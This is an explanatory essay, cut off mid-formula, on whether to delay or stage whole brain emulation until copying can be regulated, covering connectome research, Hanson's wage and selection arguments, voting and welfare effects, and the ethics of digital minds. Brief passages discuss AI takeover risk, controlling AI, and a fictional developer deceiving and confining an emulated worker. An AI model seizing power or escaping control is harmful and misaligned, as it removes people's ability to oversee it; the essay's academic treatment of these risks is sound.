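# Delaying or Staging Brain Emulation Until Copying Can Be Governed

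## Brain emulation and why copying changes its economics

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one, and the best whole-brain models so far are imperfect ones of worms and flies. People have nonetheless argued about the politics of emulation for more than thirty years, mainly because whoever holds the file could copy it, as with any other software. A human lawyer takes some twenty-five years to raise and train, but a copy of an emulated lawyer could start work as soon as somebody found a computer to run it on.

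Some of those writers want laws on copying in place before that happens. These would cover who may copy an emulation, how many copies may run, who is responsible for them and how compliance is checked. Writing such laws takes time, so these writers also propose ways to gain it. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how copying would affect an economy and partly on how close the technology is.

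### What it takes to build one

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no such memory.

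Building one takes a scan of the brain, a model of how its cells behave, and a computer large enough to run the model.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next. People then correct its mistakes, a slow job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). Because electron microscopes show shape well but chemistry badly, this connectome omits most of what a modeller would want to know about receptors, ion channels and the signalling chemicals that neurons release.

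The cell model has to supply what the scan leaves out. The commonest simple version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell as a leaky store of electric charge whose voltage u obeys

τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, u₀ the resting voltage, R the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ the time over which charge leaks away. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a pulse downstream and resets. Simulating this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. Models that track individual ion channels take from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Nobody knows how much of that detail a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle it. The settings for either kind of model come from recordings of living neurons. Different settings can produce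 the same activity, so recordings alone are often not enough to determine them, and researchers also have to stimulate cells and watch what changes.

Of the inputs to brain emulation, computing power is the closest to being available. A shorter web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale model would need roughly 10 billion billion operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A team led by Lu has already run 86 billion model neurons, about the number in a human brain, on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team estimated the model's wiring from medical brain scans made up of blocks three millimetres wide, each large enough to hold a great many neurons, so the wiring did not match any real person's.

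### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would follow if all three inputs came together. He assumed that this would happen before anyone built human-level AI, an assumption that looks much less safe in 2026 than it did then. The essay compares emulation to porting software to a new machine. A programmer who understands the language can port a program without understanding what it does, and engineers who understood single brain cells could likewise run a mind without understanding its larger organisation.

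Hanson's central example is an emulated woman who practises contract law and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with only her skills. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and that this depends on whether the copy can earn enough as a contract lawyer to reach some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she can agree even when the copy starts out in debt for its hardware, because it can repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

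In symbols (which are not Hanson's), let w be the wage a copy can earn, c its running cost, meaning hardware, power and upkeep, with the loan repayments counted in, and m whatever she requires on top of that to call the life worth living. She accepts a copy whenever

w ≥ c + m

Each acceptance adds one more contract lawyer to the market, which lowers w slightly. She keeps accepting until w falls to c + m.

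Suppose emulated lawyers differ in how much they ask for. Human lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run. Most emulations would copy themselves only if the copy earned at least $60,000 more than that, so they stop when the wage falls to $70,000. One colleague asks for only $2,000 more, so she keeps copying herself until the wage falls to $12,000. Everybody else in the trade, human or emulated, then has to accept $12,000 or leave. The argument is hard to dismiss because the typical person's preferences hardly matter, as these invented figures show. Hanson grants that most emulations might refuse to reason like this. A few who do are enough to set the wage, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep it high, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

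Trades in which no emulation has training would follow more slowly. If the wage in a trade exceeded what a willing emulation needed plus the cost of learning the trade, a lender could profit by financing copies to learn it.

All this depends on assumptions, and Hanson lists the main ones. Copying must be fast, cheap and painless. Copies must be able to afford their hardware, which in practice means that lenders exist and can expect repayment. And nobody must forcibly prevent the copying. Cheap copying depends on engineering, but lending and permission depend on law, so copying rules would act on those two conditions. A legislature that capped the number of copies, or refused to enforce loans secured on a copy's future earnings, would remove one of them.

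Even without rules, several frictions would slow the fall in wages. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most of what they know about a job by working beside others, which takes time. Work that benefits from varied thinking may gain little from additional copies of the same mind. Wages might also never fall all the way to the cost of running an emulation. Training an emulation is expensive but copying it is cheap, as with commercial software, so a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers and charge well above running cost to recover the investment. Hanson raises this possibility without saying how common it would be. The argument is economic reasoning that has no data behind it and could hardly have any, and it is more convincing about the direction of wages than about where they would settle.

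Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, because the economy would have far more workers. He thinks that people who owned shares, land or a stake in loans to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. People who live on their wages and own little else would lose out unless someone compensated them.

### Why the willing come to dominate

Copying also changes who makes up the population. Human values shift slowly between generations, partly because children take so long to arrive and don't reliably share their parents' outlook. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century and whose descendants might in principle take over, given enough generations. Copying removes both constraints, because a copy begins as an adult with exactly the values of the original, including the original's attitude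 to being copied.

Suppose that one of a thousand emulations agrees to be copied, the other 999 decline, and she and her copies double in number every month. After twenty months there would be about a million of her, and the 999 would make up less than a tenth of one percent of all emulations. The monthly rate is arbitrary, but a slower one would delay this outcome without changing it. The real rate would depend on how quickly factories could build hardware, how quickly lenders would pay for it, and how quickly the economy could absorb the new workers.

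Lenders would probably speed up this selection, because investors who want repayment will first finance capable people with modest needs and flexible values. Hanson therefore expects the early population to descend from the few people most willing to work for little pay per unit of work. (Pay is measured this way because emulations could run at different speeds.) Selection would also favor people who are less troubled by the death of a copy. Most people would refuse to make a copy that might earn a fortune but would most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Someone who regarded that loss as no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking would accept, and would on average leave more copies.

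Hanson argues, however, that willingness to copy oneself is not enough to win in the long run. People who copy themselves recklessly, for the pleasure of being numerous, gain ground at first but then lose it, because their copies earn poor returns and cannot pay for further copies. Over many rounds of copying, the advantage passes to lineages that invest well, in skills and rest as well as new copies, and that spend nothing on pleasures that earn back less than they cost. He therefore predicts a population of careful investors with few indulgences. This outcome is some way from universal misery, but also from anything present-day voters would choose.

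### The technology in December 2026

No laboratory is close to emulating a human being, and the work on smaller animals gives a fair idea of the distance.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 after fifteen years of tracing by hand, and about ten individual worms had been mapped by September 2025, according to a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The most complete working model, BAAIWorm, dates from 2024. It simulates 136 of the neurons in considerable detail, inside a simulated body with 96 muscles, and can move towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag but does little else. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, over 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict,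 because the cells also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses. Researchers have had a complete wiring diagram for forty years without producing a complete emulation of the worm, which should temper expectations about what a map of any larger brain will yield by itself.

Maps of the fruit fly's nervous system have improved quickly. A connectome of the female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024 after 33 person-years of proofreading. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a female's brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord) that also traces links to muscles and organs. The team behind it found that local loops, running from a body part to the nervous system and back, influence movement most strongly, while the central brain's influence is rather weak, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior,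 new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a connectome of the male central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the reconstruction at Google, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

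The fly also has the best-known working model. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female connectome into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant for the whole brain, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. They tuned that constant on one feeding circuit. The model, which had no body, then got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming, which is remarkable for something so crude.

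Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu heads engineering, gave the brain model a simulated body in March 2026. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey and holds shares in Eon. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust settles on them, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, the brain model computes the response, and the program uses the activity of a handful of output neurons to steer the body. The body's movement then changes what the fly senses next. Two of the output neurons control turning, and another controls forward speed.

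Eon's fly used only a handful of the more than one thousand neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron should affect the body, and they left the walking to separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The company describes the fly's vision as somewhat "decorative" so far. It is therefore hard to tell from the video how much of the behaviour comes from the connectome. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington illustrated the problem by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and training the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs, a walking fly is weak evidence of a working fly brain. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying that Eon's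 fly was "not a full blown copy". After the male connectome came out in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games, and Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In most of those with available code, the connectome did not handle every step from sensation to movement, and one fly had overlearned a single music track.

Eon's fly also cannot learn. A living male fly that females have rejected remembers it and courts less. Learning of this kind changes the strength of synapses, but in Shiu's model those strengths are fixed. Eon Systems lists plasticity, learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing from the model. Modellers do have rules for changing synapses, such as strengthening a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, but they lack the data to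 set those rules for each synapse in a particular brain. A connectome records dead tissue at a single moment, while the changes behind long-term memory unfold over hours or days in living tissue, where they are very hard to observe.

This gap matters as much to Hanson's economics as the number of neurons. An emulated lawyer who could not learn would forget each client's instructions, and no lender would finance copies of her to enter a new trade.

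No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. It has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2 percent of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons. Teams are now attempting ten cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes running in parallel, and that a serious mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. They also expect success in the mouse to trigger very large investments in human emulation, which would make it the natural warning for anyone hoping to have copying rules ready.

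Imaging a human brain would occupy about 30,000 microscopes for a decade. The largest human sample so far is again about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and its first release included only 104 fully proofread cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Recording every neuron in a living human brain seems permanently out of reach, so researchers would have to infer how cells behave from their structure, a method not yet proven even in small animals. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the survey's estimate.

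Proposals for using the remaining years take three forms. Delay would postpone the first human emulation by slowing some of the research that leads to it. A system of licensed projects would let only a few organisations create or run human emulations. Staged release would let emulated workers into the economy in steps, and regulators would allow each step only once stated conditions were met.

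## The argument for having copying rules before mass copying begins

The usual case for gaining time has five premises, which different writers supply in pieces. Put together, it runs:

1. Without rules, copying would quickly change who makes up the population and what most of its members value.
2. That change would be hard to reverse.
3. Rules made beforehand could prevent the worst of it.
4. People would use any time gained to make those rules.
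5. Waiting would cost less than it saved.

The argument depends on all five premises. If the change were slow or reversible, legislators could deal with it as it came, and extra time would not help if nobody used it. Some philosophers also argue for waiting on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to treat an emulation decently, and that argument could succeed even if this one fails.

### How quickly copying would change the population

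In Hanson's account of selection, the few people most willing to be copied soon outnumber everyone else, but he gives no date. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thought an emulated population might double in days or less, but that figure covers only copying files and leaves out building the hardware to run them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, more carefully expect numbers to grow exponentially as long as new hardware earns back its cost, so that changes which would take human populations several centuries happen within a fraction of one lifetime. That could mean two years or twenty, and twenty years would give a parliament time to pass substantial legislation.

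Some institutions would fail even if copying were relatively slow. Suppose the number of emulations doubles every year and the economy doubles every three years, with output growing far faster than in any large economy today. After twelve years there are 4,096 times as many emulations but only sixteen times as much output. If the state divides a fixed share of output among them, each gets 1/256 of what it got at the start. Bostrom concludes that a state that guaranteed an income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt at any plausible rate of growth.

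Voting has the same weakness. If a single emulation's copies doubled every year, they would outnumber a hundred million human voters after 27 years, or after 27 months if they doubled monthly. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their production. Otherwise, they say, whatever reproduces fastest will override the values of existing governments and electorates.

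People alive today would keep their values but become a minority. This matters only to the extent that the copies can use their numbers, by voting, claiming support, bidding down wages or fighting. I have little doubt that numbers would matter for votes and welfare payments, because each copy entitled to them would add another vote or claim.

The premise is weaker for property, because present owners could keep what they have for as long as courts protected them.

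### Whether the change could be undone

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways in which competition might permanently remove what people value.

In the scenario he calls the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules taken from different minds. An emulation first replaces its own arithmetic module with a better one rented from a specialist firm. It then outsources language, and finally lets a certified executive module scan its goals and manage its affairs. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking lose business to those that don't. The process could end in a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

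In the other scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, games, sex and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors reproduce. Under different conditions the same tastes might be a handicap, and selection would favour minds content with drudgery.

Much play and art may be display, like the peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubts that such display would remain useful. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its qualities more efficiently than the mind could demonstrate them by writing a poem. And some costly displays have little value in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch, a ceremony in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth. These points show only that display might fail to protect what people value. Bostrom claims no more than that, since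 he sees no strong reason either for or against assuming that competition leads to that failure by default.

The paper gives only limited support to the argument from irreversibility. Bostrom allows that people with ordinary human interests could survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the population. He still counts this as a disaster, because the rest of the population would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But a government that arrived late could still tax and restrict the use of the remaining resources, though its main difficulty would be the copies already running.

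If a legislature found ten million copies of one woman, all made before any law forbade it, it could delete them, but there are ethical objections to doing so. Bostrom considers people who would happily give up leisure to multiply, and finds it hard to see any practical and ethical way to remove them from a population. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that destroying a person is normally a serious wrong, and that those who knowingly create a dangerous mind can hardly plead self-defence when they destroy it. Anders Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, similarly says that where it is unethical to pull the plug on a biological person, it is also unethical to do so to the emulation.

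The legislature might instead stop the copies and store their files. That is gentler, because someone could restart them, but storage with no date for revival comes close to deletion. The legislature could also let them run but deny them the vote. Bostrom and Shulman think a state might justifiably limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even if they had the same moral status as anyone else, because the limit would remove a motive for making them. This justification is much better if the law existed before the copies did. Copies made lawfully have a stronger claim to equal treatment, and a legislature that stripped them of rights afterwards would be punishing people for how they came to exist. I think this is the best reason for having rules before mass copying rather than soon after it.

 

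A cap on further copying could be adopted at any time, and the effect of adopting it late depends on how fast the number of copies grows. If the number doubles every month, a six-month delay would multiply the copies in existence by 64. If it doubles every year, the same delay would multiply them by about 1.4. The cap would also be harder to pass once copies, or the firms that profit from them, had a say in the vote.

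### What rules could prevent

Bostrom argues that screening out everyone who wants to multiply would not work, because some people alive now already want to and others would come to want it as they grew and learned. The remaining option is to change which ways of living are profitable. A government could tax minds that outsource their thinking and subsidise those that keep the full range of human interests. He prefers this to a ban because, under a tax, outsourcing would continue where it was most productive. A cap or a fee on copies works in the same way, by reducing what people gain from copying themselves without changing how much they want to do it.

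Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that people who value such lives could protect them by private spending alone. Stronger groups might seize their property or manipulate the law to take it. Their own values might drift. And each person who wants such minds to exist in the far future would benefit from others' contributions, and so would be tempted to let others pay.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because a country that held back its most productive minds would lose ground to countries that did not. A singleton is his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code with means of enforcing itself. If he is right, a national copying law could slow but not prevent the long-run outcome he fears,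 and a few years' delay is unlikely to produce a singleton. He also concedes that a singleton would raise the risk of permanent global oppression. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Chomanski expects several competing institutions to protect emulations from mistreatment better than a monopoly would.

The premise is easier to defend if "the worst" means more immediate harms. Without controlling the course of evolution, a single country could stop copies from swamping its elections, require whoever creates a copy to support it, and set a minimum standard of living for copies.

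Enforcing copying rules requires knowing what is running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memory of everything else. Anyone could check its source code. But nobody could build such an inspector until digital minds of roughly human ability existed, so it could not be ready for the first of them.

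Theft is a harder problem, since one stolen file could start an unlicensed population. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought that developing emulation openly would make it safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if their insecurity was deep and unavoidable. They tentatively leaned towards thinking the computers could be secured. Copying rules also depend on that security, which a legislature cannot create by passing a statute.

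### Whether anyone would use the time

Bostrom and Shulman expect that a dramatic breakthrough could suddenly produce political energy for regulation. Legislators would then draw on whatever ideas were current, and since a respected research field takes years to build, scholars need to start early. This supports early scholarship much more than early legislation. In the same document, they call demands for government regulation premature because so little is known, and they expect no meaningful regulation until AI capabilities advance dramatically.

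Early work on rules may also address the wrong problem. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that *Propositions* is too conservative and too human-centred, because it adapts the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the concepts behind that declaration will not survive. This objection applies less to early human emulations, who would at least begin with human psychology, than to stranger kinds of mind. But even for emulations, a rule that counts persons becomes hard to apply once minds can split, merge and share modules.

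Hanson is more doubtful about preparation in general. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* describes three positions held by other people. Some want delay to allow more time for serious thought. Others want visible efforts to begin sooner, because they fear that serious thought will not start until then. A third group believes that early publicity makes such transitions go worse, and cites nanotechnology. Hanson's own estimate, which he calls weak, is that neither delay nor early publicity would help much.

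He has been firmer about AI. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asked listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 assigned to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to be useful, and their successors would have had more resources to spend. He also worried that after years of early alarm, the public would ignore later warnings. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he added that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing their concrete details, and that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

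Hanson's rule is to start building a field only about as long before it is needed as it takes to build. That is reasonable, but it requires a decent forecast. In the same interview, he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, which looks badly wrong seven years later. Anyone who had relied on that estimate would have started too late. Emulation may be easier to see coming, because researchers would probably emulate a mouse before a human.

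The worry about visibility has an awkward consequence for delay. Let V be the year in which some demonstration, perhaps an emulated mouse, persuades legislators to take the matter seriously, and let T be the year of the first working human emulation. The time available for serious lawmaking is

T − V

Slowing all the research by ten years makes both V and T ten years later, so the time between them stays the same. Lawmakers gain time only if the delay falls between V and T, or if the demonstration happens earlier, which requires no delay.

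Scholars have studied the ethics of brain emulation without waiting for V. Sandberg published an overview in 2014, and the Mimir Center held a workshop on the ethics and philosophy of the subject in 2025. But thirty-two years after Hanson's first essay, the literature is still small, and it would be optimistic to assume that another ten years of similar work would produce an agency with inspectors.

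### What waiting would cost

*Hurry Or Delay Ems?* is the most useful list of these costs, partly because Hanson also gives reasons on the other side. The original post has seven considerations, and he later added more from readers' comments.

Two of the drawbacks of delay concern safety, because civilisation would stay more vulnerable to disasters until emulations arrived. Emulations would make civilisation richer sooner, and Hanson thinks a richer and more capable civilisation is less likely to die out in most kinds of disaster. Emulations would also survive a biological disaster especially well, since biological viruses can't infect software.

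Hanson also thinks the transition to emulations would be dangerous, because civilisation would be unusually vulnerable during it to collapse or a seizure of central power. He believes the order in which the technologies mature affects this danger, and that some ways of delaying would make the transition more sudden.

Hanson also argues that people who fear a single self-improving AI could take over the world, and who first want proof that AI can be controlled, have reason to delay emulation along with most other AI technology. If such proof is impossible, however, people will have to control AI as it develops, and they would do that better as numerous, fast emulations. Finally, the universe appears empty, which suggests that something usually stops life from spreading. Hanson says this should raise our estimates of the risk of disasters that leave nothing behind. It should not much raise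 estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, presumably because a victorious AI would itself spread through space.

Delay would also prevent or postpone the lives of emulations. Some people think emulations working for subsistence wages would be an abomination, while others think an enormous number of them would be an enormous good if their lives were worth living. Hanson is confident that the lives would be numerous and worth living. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, agrees that much depends on how a typical emulated worker would feel, and warns against judging this by imagining oneself at work forever without one's family. Workers selected for their jobs might enjoy them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that hardware owners would have reason to erase outdated minds often and replace them with more productive ones, so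 many lives would be very short.

In comments, readers raised a harm from delay that many people would put first. Human beings might live on as emulations, and an emulation that was not poor need never die. Roughly sixty million people die each year, so if delay postpones affordable scanning by a year, those among them who would have chosen to be scanned and could have paid will lose their lives. Hanson notes that the argument reverses if scanning kills the person and the emulation is somebody else. Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma, but many people would disagree.

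Hanson gives most weight to the danger of the transition, followed by the resilience of a richer civilisation, and he thinks both favour speed. He gives less weight to the points about AI because he thinks a sudden takeover by one machine is unlikely. On balance, he most favours speeding up the modelling of brain cells, favours speeding up scanning less strongly, and weakly favours delaying computing hardware.

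Hanson's verdict on the original seven considerations leaves out the one closest to copying rules, which he added later from the comments. Some people hope the world will soon organise to regulate how future people change through competition, so they want to postpone anything that speeds up the change. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that a similar worry about AI is really a worry about change in general, and that people who hold it should try to slow all large changes. But someone can accept ordinary social change and still object to a technology that might replace an electorate within a few years.

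Different values lead to different verdicts, even among people who agree on the facts. Take someone who cares chiefly about the very long future. Let Δp be the amount by which a delay of d years raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, and r the yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe that emulations would have averted. For small risks, and setting aside any danger that the delay itself creates, waiting is worthwhile when

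Δp > r · d

If r were, for illustration, 0.1 percent, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one percentage point. The lives postponed during those ten years barely affect this calculation. One commenter on Hanson's post made this point by comparing a few years of humanlike emulations with the trillions of years that might follow.

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would put the deaths first and might refuse even a short delay. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people to the world would not count the uncreated lives. On that view, as *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, the case for creating digital minds depends on whether it benefits people who already exist. Someone who considers subsistence labour degrading, even if the labourer is cheerful, would count many of Hanson's benefits as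 harms.

Nobody has an estimate of Δp. It depends on whether the rules would work and whether anyone would write them in time, so doubts about either weaken the claim that waiting does more good than harm.

### Waiting until people know how to treat emulations

Bradley and Saad argue for postponement without relying on claims about evolution or wages. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that in 2080 creates a digital worker named Emma and trains her to be safe and useful. Her early versions are confused, as if dreaming or psychotic. The company erases her memory whenever she makes a bad choice, deceives her about whether she has escaped, and uses fear and stress to drive out unwanted thoughts. It resets her to her most productive moods, such as just after a nap at the end of a holiday. After some ten billion subjective years of testing with many copies, it puts her on the market.

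Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this history. OpenMind wrongs Emma in how it creates and destroys her, and in making her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. There may be other harms that humans cannot imagine. OpenMind cannot just skip the training, because an unaligned Emma (one whose goals conflicted with human values) would be dangerous. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they can resolve these problems.

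Emma is called a whole-brain emulation, but OpenMind builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers, sets many of her parameters to averages across them, and spends millions of subjective years turning the result into a coherent mind. She is a new person with a humanlike brain design, not a model of any one person's brain. In the story, no one is close to being able to upload an individual human.

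Because of this difference, only part of the argument carries over. A faithful emulation of a contract lawyer would arrive with her own values and memories, so nobody would have to manufacture a personality by trial and error. She could also agree to the scan beforehand, which Emma never could. Those facts weaken the complaints about brainwashing and creation without consent, but not those about confinement, exploitation, deletion or the lack of a vote, all of which an owner could inflict on a perfect copy as easily as on Emma. Consent does not settle the matter either. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, and Hanson's economic analysis implies that employers would look for such a person.

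The first attempts at faithful emulation might also resemble Emma's early stages. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that their makers would have a duty to look after them. In the passage BioEdge quotes, he foresees a growing number of such "patients", who would need costly resources, have no realistic hope of a cure and contribute nothing further to the research.

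*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* offers a general answer to sceptics who doubt that software feels anything. It argues that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible artificial minds would not differ from human beings in any relevant way. Whether running on silicon is itself a relevant difference remains disputed. Bradley and Saad reply that certainty is unnecessary. They would put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. But they argue that even a 1 percent chance, a level of risk no airline may impose on its passengers, would require a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they live.

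OpenMind could answer that Emma's life is good on the whole and that the alternative was never to create her. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for the good parts, since most shoppers will not pay extra for meat from animals that lived well. They add that compensation does not cancel a wrong, and that pleasure given to later copies does nothing for the ones OpenMind deleted. OpenMind could also point to what civilisation loses by waiting. They reply that history is full of atrocities against outsiders committed for the good of one's own group, so such reasoning needs very strong justification. This is persuasive about mistreating Emma for other people's benefit, but less persuasive about the deaths that a delay might cause, because those who die waiting also have claims, and Bradley and Saad give no way to weigh those claims against Emma's.

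This argument supports a different kind of delay, one that applies to the first human emulation even if nobody ever copies it. It requires not only laws but also knowledge about consciousness and welfare, and it has no obvious end date because researchers may never agree on which systems are conscious. Bradley and Saad mention a global moratorium on deep learning and emulation systems beyond the current frontier, but concede that it may be unrealistic. Their milder proposals are research funding, legal protections, bans on particular designs, and taxes that rise with a system's signs of moral status and with how badly its owner treats it.

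Animal emulations would raise these questions first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers their moral status uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. Under that principle, an experiment that would be cruel to a living mouse also needs a justification when performed on an emulated one. Laboratories would have to work out rules for these experiments well before anyone scanned a human brain.

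## Which technology to slow: scanning, brain modelling or computing

A government that wanted to postpone the first human emulation could slow brain scanning, the modelling of brain cells or computing, and let the other two continue. Its choice would affect both the date of the first emulation and the number that could run that day. That number would affect how long legislators had between the first emulation and mass copying.

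### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential development means slowing some technologies and speeding up others so that they arrive in a safer order. Bostrom (2002) first stated the idea in *Existential Risks*. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, because the world has many independent states with limited powers of surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a little cheating does little harm, but one breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could kill everybody. Governments do have some influence over the speed and order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and bring forward beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, drugs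 and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Later versions of the idea are aimed at policymakers. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggests that it could guide government research funding and regulation, as well as philanthropists and companies. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of climate policy, where favouring the development of low-emission technologies has provided substitutes for riskier ones. In a chapter on the same theme, Sandberg, who also worked on that paper, finds a precedent in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attacks impractical.

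Brain emulation does not fit this pattern well, because a better microscope does not protect against a faster chip, and neither does much harm alone. The order in which the technologies arrive matters here because it affects what the rest of the world has already built by the time the last one needed for emulation is ready.

Let H be the year in which somebody can afford a computer large enough for a human emulation, S the year in which scanning is good enough, and M the year in which cell models are good enough. The first emulation arrives in year

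T = max(H, S, M)

A general slowdown of ten years delays scanning, brain modelling and computing equally, so the world when the first emulation arrives looks much as it would have anyway, only ten years later. Slowing just one of them changes the gaps between the dates when they are ready. If scanning was going to be ready last, delaying it alone by ten years gives computing ten more years to improve before the first emulation. Slowing scanning a little doesn't postpone the emulation at all if scanning was going to be ready well before the cell models.

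### How a hardware overhang builds up

Suppose brain emulation lacks only working cell models. While neuroscientists develop them, manufacturers keep making chips for other uses, so the stock of chips grows and computing gets cheaper. Once someone publishes models that work, engineers can run an emulation on existing chips. Because an emulation is a file, each additional copy needs only another set of chips. The number of emulations that could run in the first month therefore depends on how much computing accumulated during the wait. This accumulated computing is called the hardware overhang.

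Now suppose that computing is the last of the three technologies to be ready. Laboratories have good scans and good cell models, and have perhaps emulated a mouse, but nobody can afford a machine large enough for a human. The first human emulation takes all the computing its makers can pay for. A second takes as much again, so the number of emulations rises only as chips get cheaper or other people spend similar sums.

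The largest population that could run on the first day is

N = f · C / (k · v)

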